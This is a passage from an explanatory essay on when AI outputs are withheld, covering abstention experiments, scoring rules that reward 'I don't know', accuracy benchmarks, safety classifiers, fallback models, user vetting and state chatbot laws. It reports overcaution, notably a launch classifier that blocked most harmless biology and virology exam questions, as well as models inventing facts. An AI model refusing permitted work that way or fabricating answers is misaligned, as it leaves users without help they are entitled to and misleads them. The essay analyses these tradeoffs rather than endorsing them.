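If all errors are equally bad, the selective block is now slightly worse than showing everything. Each percentage point of lost accuracy adds 1.7 errors, so a drop of about 5.4 points cancels the selective block's advantage.

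The blanket block doesn't change, because people who have no AI have no abstentions to interpret. If an error on an unfamiliar case is *k* times as bad as one on a familiar case, the blanket block has the lower total when

135 + 15*k* < 44.1 + 25.6*k*,

which is when *k* is above about 8.6. Before the drop in accuracy, *k* had to be above about 19.4. At the other end, the selective block beats showing everything only when *k* is above about 1.2, up from 0.54. It is still the best policy at *k* = 5, with a weighted total of 172, compared with 210 for the blanket block and 227 for showing everything.

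An organisation can recover much of this loss by blocking fewer good outputs. In the example, more than half of the blocked cases are familiar ones that the detector stopped by mistake. If the detector wrongly blocked 5% of familiar cases instead of 10%, total errors would fall from 69.7 to about 61, even if people's accuracy stayed at 78%.

The seven-point drop is only an illustration, since it comes from one study and could be due to chance. But it shows how much the case for a selective block depends on an assumption that simulations don't test. Estimates of the value of information have the same problem. To estimate a person's loss without an output, an organisation should use decisions by people who knew the system had abstained.

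### Advice after an abstention

Abstentions may also affect how people treat the advice they still get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose or how to invest retirement savings. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose one, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they were right.

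One group received advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI gives advice only when it would be highly valuable. On two randomly chosen decisions from the third through the sixth, this second group saw only "No advice available." On the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups, always recommending a good option that the participant had not picked. The researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

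The results depended on how people rated their own financial knowledge. Among the 115 with the highest ratings, whom Wolczynski and colleagues call experts, 38.2% of recommendations led to a switch in the group that always got advice and 53.3% in the group with abstentions. Among the other 340, the figures were 73.4% and 68.1%. The fall among these non-experts could be due to chance, but the difference between how experts and non-experts reacted is unlikely to be. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers set a lower bar for counting someone as an expert.

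The accuracy of participants' first answers did not predict how they reacted when the AI abstained. These experts were people who considered themselves knowledgeable, so an organisation can't assume that its most accurate staff will react the same way.

The abstentions seem to have kept the experts' acceptance of advice from falling. When their first answer was wrong, experts initially accepted advice 57% of the time in the group with constant advice and 61% of the time in the group that had not yet seen an abstention. Later, acceptance fell to 41% with constant advice and was 67% in the group with abstentions.

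The decline may have another cause. When the AI abstained for one group, it told the other group to switch to the alternative good option, even if their own choice was already good. Participants with constant advice therefore experienced about three disagreements with the AI before the last two decisions, while the others experienced about one. Experts may have grown tired of having their good answers corrected. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that experts who had experienced more disagreements accepted less advice later, but the group with constant advice included only 55 experts, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

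### How much does mental effort explain?

Wolczynski and colleagues think that abstentions helped experts by sparing them the effort of comparing the AI's advice with their own opinion. Each time a confident person receives advice, she has to decide whether to give up an answer she believes in, and doing this repeatedly is tiring. A less confident person may find it harder to decide alone than to weigh the advice, so an abstention leaves her with more work.

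After the last decision, participants rated how demanding the AI's advice had been on a five-point scale. Experts gave an average rating of 2.64 in the group that always received advice and 2.14 in the group where the AI sometimes abstained. Non-experts averaged 2.81 in both groups. People who reported more effort also accepted less advice.

This fits the explanation, but the estimated effect is small. Lower effort accounted for an increase of about 2.3 percentage points in experts' acceptance, out of a difference of about 15. Either something else explains most of the difference, or the three survey questions measured effort poorly. People also answered those questions after deciding, so those who had accepted the advice may have remembered it as easier to deal with.

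If effort does matter, it is a reason to withhold advice that is correct but of little use. A doctor who has already chosen the right drug gains little from a paragraph recommending an equally good one. An organisation could hide such advice from experienced staff even if it had no doubt that the advice was accurate.

### What random abstention can show

The AI's advice was always sound and its abstentions were random, so the abstentions neither filtered out mistakes nor singled out the hardest questions. The experts must have become more receptive because of the whole experience of using a system that sometimes gives no advice, including the instructions that explained why. The instructions alone probably don't explain the change, since the two groups of experts accepted advice at similar rates until the first abstention.

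The design leaves out the main benefit of a selective block, which is that it withholds bad advice. In this study, every abstention withheld something useful, and people's final answers show the cost:

| Correct final answers | Constant advice | Some abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, decisions 3–6 | 85% | 82% |
| Experts, decisions 7–8 | 78% | 87% |
| Others, decisions 3–6 | 93% | 84% |
| Others, decisions 7–8 | 90% | 85% |

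Over these six decisions, experts averaged about five correct answers both with constant advice and with abstentions, so what they gained later roughly made up for the advice they had missed. The other participants averaged about 5.5 correct answers with constant advice and 5.1 with abstentions, so withholding sound advice at random left them worse off overall.

The experiment also can't show whether the experts became better at judging advice. Accepting more of it was never harmful here, since the AI recommended a good option every time. If the AI had made mistakes and the experts had also accepted more of its wrong advice, they would have lost some or all of the benefit. The study also doesn't show how people interpret an abstention that actually indicates a difficult case, as it would in a hospital.

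Still, the effect could be as large as the loss on blocked cases. The 1,000-case example assumed that people follow all the advice they see. Suppose instead that they accept only some of the advice that contradicts their first answer. The selective block leaves advice visible on 810 familiar cases, where the AI is right 12 percentage points more often than people are. Each percentage-point rise in acceptance of the contradicting advice then prevents about one error. A rise of 15 points, as among the experts, would prevent about 15 errors, slightly more than the 12 that the drop to 78% added on blocked cases. A fall of five points would add about five errors.

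These figures combine treatment decisions by clinicians with financial choices by people online, so they are only a rough guide. But they suggest that the same selective block could work well for a team of confident specialists and badly for a team of beginners. An organisation that measured only the average might see no effect, because the two results could cancel out.

### Silence, an announcement or a warning

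An organisation that doubts an AI's output can hide it without comment, replace it with a notice that the AI is abstaining, or show it with a warning. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) compared all three in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked 198 people to look for animals in photographs from a set of 80 taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. An AI had deferred on all 80 because it was likely to do worse than a person, and the researchers chose them so that the AI was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each kind of message. The last two figures below follow from averages in the paper.

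| What participants saw with the photograph | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| A notice that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The notice and the AI's prediction | about 59% |
| The AI's prediction alone | about 56.5% |

The notice worked best, and Bondi and colleagues suspect this is because people took it as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. They did not record how long people looked at each photograph, which might have helped test this explanation.

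Adding the prediction removed most of the benefit. People tended to struggle with the same photographs as the AI, so when it was wrong they were often unsure and easily misled. Compared with no message, seeing the prediction alone lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when the AI was wrong and raised it by 5.1 when the AI was right. If people always reacted this way, showing the prediction would help only if it was right more than

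8.7 / (8.7 + 5.1) ≈ 63%

of the time. The AI was right on 57.7% of all the photographs on which it deferred, so hiding its predictions was the better choice.

A warning makes more sense where people have little information of their own. If they would be right on 55% of the doubtful cases and the AI on 60%, hiding its output could cause more mistakes than it prevents. Li and Steyvers' dot experiment suggests that people can learn how much weight to give a doubtful answer if they soon find out whether it was right. Without such feedback, as in the Serengeti task, a brief warning may not be enough to stop them following a bad prediction.

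In Bondi's Serengeti task, people were more accurate when a notice said the AI had deferred than when they saw no message, while Jabbour's clinicians missed more treatments when the AI deferred than when they had no AI. These results are compatible, because an announced abstention may be better than silence and still worse than having no AI. Neither study made all three comparisons. Bondi's participants had all practised with the AI, and they saw the photographs without a message among others with one, so no group worked without AI. Jabbour's study did not test a blank space in place of the notice.

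The tasks also differed. In Bondi and colleagues' study, people had to decide whether each photograph contained an animal, with nothing else on the screen to distract them. Jabbour's clinicians had to judge three diseases while the AI advised on some and deferred on the rest. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other data or more expert users, although the notice also helped the two wildlife experts who tried the task.

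Withholding advice without saying so has a further drawback when a system normally flags only problems. For example, a hospital might stop showing its X-ray program's advice on children. If the program usually marks suspicious areas and leaves healthy lungs unmarked, a doctor looking at a child's X-ray can't tell whether the program found nothing or its advice was withheld. She may take the lack of marks as reassurance and miss a disease she would have found without the program. A notice on each child's image would prevent that mistake, provided she doesn't take the notice itself as a sign of health.

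The wording of the notice probably matters, but these studies offer little guidance on it. Clinicians saw that the model "defers to you", which they could have read as praise for their judgment or as a sign that the model had no answer. Participants in the finance study believed that the AI withheld advice when it would add little, which might have reassured them about their own answer. A notice could give doctors both a reason and an instruction: "This program is unreliable for children. Check for pneumonia as you would without it." The hospital could show that notice to half of its doctors and a plain one to the other half, then compare how many cases of pneumonia each group misses.

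## Can a chatbot's answers be restricted without refusing whole subjects?

An X-ray program has one job, so a hospital can describe its doubtful cases in a word or two, such as "children". People ask a chatbot about everything from tax to toxicology, and its developer might withhold an answer because it may be wrong or because it may help someone do harm. These problems need different remedies, since a more knowledgeable model makes fewer mistakes but its answers are also more useful to an attacker. They also affect users differently. A nurse who asks for a drug dose is better off getting "I don't know" than a wrong number, but withholding the correct dose because a poisoner might misuse it leaves her worse off and benefits only other people.

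### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Some errors like these are expected, because birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

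Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but developers tend to judge models by tests that discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai's team examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

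*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

if it answers, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, an error costs three points. A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% it should decline, because it can expect to lose 0.2 points. This is Chow's rule with the cost of withholding an answer set at 1 − *t*.

Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the instructions because a model otherwise has no information about how bad an error would be. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested Gemma 27B, a Google model, without a stated threshold. The model answered unless its confidence was below about 39%, which would make sense only if a wrong answer lost about 0.63 points. That penalty may suit a pub quiz, but it is too small for a question about drug doses. The model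 declined more often when the instructions set a higher threshold, so a hospital and a quiz app could in principle use the same model with different thresholds.

### How many answers does it cost?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on subjects including law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an error takes away one point, as it would at *t* = 0.5. In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 54. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it got 11% wrong and declined or only partly answered the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly (68%) but had a net score of 46.

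These figures are enough to work out roughly how each model handled 100 questions, and how they would compare if errors cost more or less:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 22 |
| Declined or answered in part | 37 | 10 |
| Score if an error costs nothing | 59 | 68 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | 54 | 46 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | 45 | 2 |

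Gemini gave about 9 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks an error does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The comparison doesn't measure only caution, because the two models also know different things. Fable 5.1 might have declined more often if the instructions had included a three-point penalty for each error.

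Avoiding the last few errors can mean giving up many answers. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, gave a wrong answer in only 4% of the cases where it didn't give a right one, the lowest rate in the test. But its net score was not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and must have declined or only partly answered about half or more. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026 the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an earlier version of the test, was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

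The best models have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when the test began in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13. The questions have since become harder, so the rise in the top score from 13 to 54 probably understates the progress. But a model can gain knowledge without getting better at declining to answer when it doesn't know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was more accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made up facts slightly more often.

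### Harmless questions that look harmful

A gardener who asks which plants would poison a dog is probably trying to keep a dog safe. Developers call it over-refusal when a chatbot declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. They measure it by writing harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and counting how many the model refuses.

By this measure, over-refusal is rare. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) gives a rate of 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for its predecessor, a difference that chance could easily explain. Later that year, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety* reported a higher rate for Opus 4.5, 0.23%, or about one request in 430. The harmless prompts it refused were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. In 2026, Anthropic described Opus 5's rate as among the lowest of any recent model, and its *System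 Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests.

Anthropic chose the prompts for these tests, and an average over many subjects can hide a serious problem in one subject. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at its launch in June 2026. But in a small test published on the website seconds0, its safety classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions. It blocked 11 of the 15 questions on virology and all 15 on high-school biology, so a pupil revising for a biology exam would have found Fable 5 almost useless. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

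Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because harmless and dangerous work can look the same. Scientists who make a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the germ it protects against. People who want to make a weapon can also disguise their questions as research. Anthropic's alternative was to withhold the model from everyone, including programmers and lawyers, for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

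On 7 August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic replaced the classifier with one that blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. Its staff had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. A looser threshold would also reduce the number of blocks, so the drop alone doesn't show that the classifier became better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Anthropic reports that the new version still generally catches dangerous content, but gives no detection rate.

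Like other alarms for rare events, even a very good classifier will mostly give false alarms. If one biology question in 10,000 is dangerous, a classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 105 harmless questions for each dangerous one it catches. How the chatbot handles flagged questions therefore matters a great deal.

### Answering the safe part

A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests either answers in full or not at all, depending on what the user seems to intend. This is a problem when someone asks how a certain poison affects the body, because the question could come from a nurse or from someone planning a murder. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, describes a way to train models based on whether the answer is safe instead. A model trained this way might list the symptoms and explain when to call an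 ambulance, but leave out the lethal dose.

The researchers first train the model to reason about written safety rules. They then use reinforcement learning, scoring each answer the model produces. Helpful answers score higher, including those that help only indirectly by suggesting a safer alternative. Unsafe answers lose points in proportion to the harm they could do, so an answer that reveals a minor detail loses fewer points than one that gives full instructions.

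OpenAI reports that GPT-5, which it trained this way, was more helpful than its earlier model o3 and safer on questions with both harmless and harmful uses. GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI also found these benefits in controlled experiments. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious version, in which the model still refuses but explains why and suggests something constructive.

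A partial answer is valuable only if the safe part is useful by itself. A nurse can use a list of poisoning symptoms even if the chatbot withholds the lethal dose. But a security engineer who needs to know whether an attack would work on her company's server gains little from a general description of such attacks.

### Passing the question to a weaker model

The engineer might get more help from a less capable model that answers her question in full. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, uses different fallbacks for different subjects, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains:

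| What the classifier flags | What happens |
|---|---|
| Riskier cybersecurity work, such as penetration testing | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with possible harmful uses, such as some virology and toxicology | Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on developing the most advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Anthropic blocks the request |

When Anthropic's apps switch a conversation to a weaker model, they show the user a notice and label the answer. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses and they can reword the request. The classifiers check files and search results as well as the user's own words, so something in a document can trigger a switch even when the user's question about it is harmless.

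The label "with fallback" beside a model's test score means that a weaker model may have answered some of the questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how this complicated testing of Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and testers had to search the logs to find them. Customers who connected their own software to the model got a refusal instead, unless they had set up a fallback. Two testers could therefore get different scores for the same model.

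How much a fallback hurts a harmless user depends on how much worse the weaker model's answers are. The difference seems to have been small for the programmers who went back to Opus 4.8 when the government's order suspended Fable 5. It is larger for a drug researcher who chose the stronger model because the weaker one couldn't do the work. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research, even after the August update.

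Using a weaker model as a fallback prevents little harm if it could help an attacker almost as much as the stronger one. Anthropic considers Opus 5 safe enough for this role because it is less capable than Fable 5 in biology. A developer has to repeat that comparison each time it replaces the weaker model.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards, invisible to users, that restricted its help with developing rival language models. The company later made them visible and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It had hidden them because people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be more robust and takes longer to build. An invisible one could be narrower and affect fewer harmless requests. But a user who doesn't know about a restriction may mistake a worse answer for the model's best.

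### Checking the user instead of the question

A request to look for weak points in a bank's network reads the same whether it comes from the bank's security team or a thief. No classifier can identify which of them sent it from the wording alone, so some developers check who is asking and give approved users wider access.

OpenAI has restricted the answers of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, without refusing whole subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model turned known software flaws into working attacks in every task of one test, while an earlier OpenAI model did so in 78.5% of tasks. Defenders can use this ability to find and repair flaws, but attackers would value it too. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full cyber features to a small group of testers.

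NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two models Anthropic announced on 9 November are the same underneath. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme.

Vetting solves the drug researcher's problem if her employer qualifies. A student, or a volunteer who maintains free software, may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose, and even an approved organisation may have to wait for access. For example, Anthropic did not at first offer Opus 5.5 through its cyber verification programme. Vetting also doesn't prevent wrong answers, which a qualified professional can receive as easily as anyone else.

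### Illinois, Utah and New York

Developers choose these restrictions themselves, but lawmakers have begun to impose broader ones. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy with *Public Act 104-0054*, which allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. They may use AI to schedule appointments, send bills and keep records, but they may not let it treat clients directly or make therapeutic decisions by itself. If it drafts a treatment plan, a professional has to review and approve it. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

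The act exempts self-help and educational material that doesn't claim to offer therapy. A company can't sell an "AI therapist", but a chatbot can presumably still explain what a panic attack is. How the act applies to a general chatbot that comforts a distressed user is less clear. The act's definition of therapeutic communication includes reassurance and empathy, but only in a clinical or professional setting.

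Under the ban, it would be illegal to offer a program directly to patients even if trials showed that it helped them as much as a human therapist. The act also sets no date for reviewing the ban, so it could remain in force by default, as the suppression of Guam's altitude warning did.

Utah's H.B. 452, also from 2025, instead lets companies offer mental health chatbots but requires the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI. This protects people who might think they are talking to a person, but it does little to help those who already know it's a machine judge whether its advice is any good.

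A bill in New York, S7263, would go further than either. StateScoop reported that it advanced from a Senate committee by 6 votes to 0 in early 2026 and would let users sue the owners of chatbots that give legal or medical advice. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026) explains that the bill covers "substantive" answers that only a licensed professional could lawfully give. Companies that deploy a chatbot would be liable, but developers that only license the technology to them would not. Chatbots would also have to disclose that they are not human, but JD Supra's article of the same title notes that this would not protect their owners from liability.

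Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the bill covers far more than chatbots that pose as lawyers, and leaves courts to guess at the line between information and professional advice. A company that can't tell where that line is may have its chatbot refuse the whole subject to be safe.

Liability could have this effect even if the line were clear. Suppose a company earns 10 cents per answer, and one wrong answer in 10,000 leads to damages of $10,000. Each wrong answer then costs the company $1 on average, ten times what it earns from an answer. By Kalai's formula, it should answer only when it is more than 91% confident. If users would be right only 60% of the time without help, they would benefit from many answers that the company has good reason to withhold. The company pays for harmful answers but earns only 10 cents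 from a helpful one, even if it prevents a tenant's eviction.

### Why some people want a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that users can't tell good advice from bad, and that the worst advice can be fatal. *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), from IDFPR, the state agency that enforces the Illinois act, presents the act as protection for patients. New York's sponsors cite a warning from the American Psychological Association that chatbots that pose as therapists and reinforce users' thinking instead of challenging it could lead vulnerable people to harm themselves or others.

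Users do seem to struggle to judge answers. Participants in Marcoccia's film quizzes, for example, were overconfident. Participants in Bean's medical trial would have lost little if the chatbots had been blocked, since the chatbots helped them no more than their usual sources did. Today's best models are more accurate, but that doesn't make their remaining errors easier to spot, and may make them harder to spot if users see so few that they stop checking.

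The better a narrower restriction works, the worse the most serious errors must be to justify a ban. Suppose a therapy chatbot helps in 990 of 1,000 conversations and does serious harm in the other 10. A ban is better than no restriction if each harmful conversation does more than 99 times as much damage as a helpful one does good. If a filter could stop 80% of the harmful conversations and 10% of the helpful ones, leaving 2 harmful and 891 helpful, the ban would be better than the filter only if that ratio were above about 445. Many people would still choose the ban if one of the two remaining harmful conversations could end in a suicide.

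A filter may also work less well for therapy than for chemistry. A poison recipe is dangerous on its own, but a chatbot that agrees too readily with a depressed user might cause harm over several weeks, through replies that each look kind. A classifier that checks one answer at a time could miss all of these replies.

The benefit of a helpful conversation depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Someone who would have seen a therapist loses little from a ban, but someone who can't afford one may get no help at all. Others may use a general chatbot that doesn't call itself a therapist, much as some Italians looked for ways around the block on ChatGPT. The Illinois act doesn't require anyone to find out which of these happens most. The state could survey people who used therapy chatbots before the ban about where they now go for help.

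The argument for a ban is weaker when users can check the advice. A tenant who asks how much notice her landlord must give can compare the answer with the law, especially if the chatbot links to it. She has no similar source for checking a chatbot's claim that her family would be better off without her.
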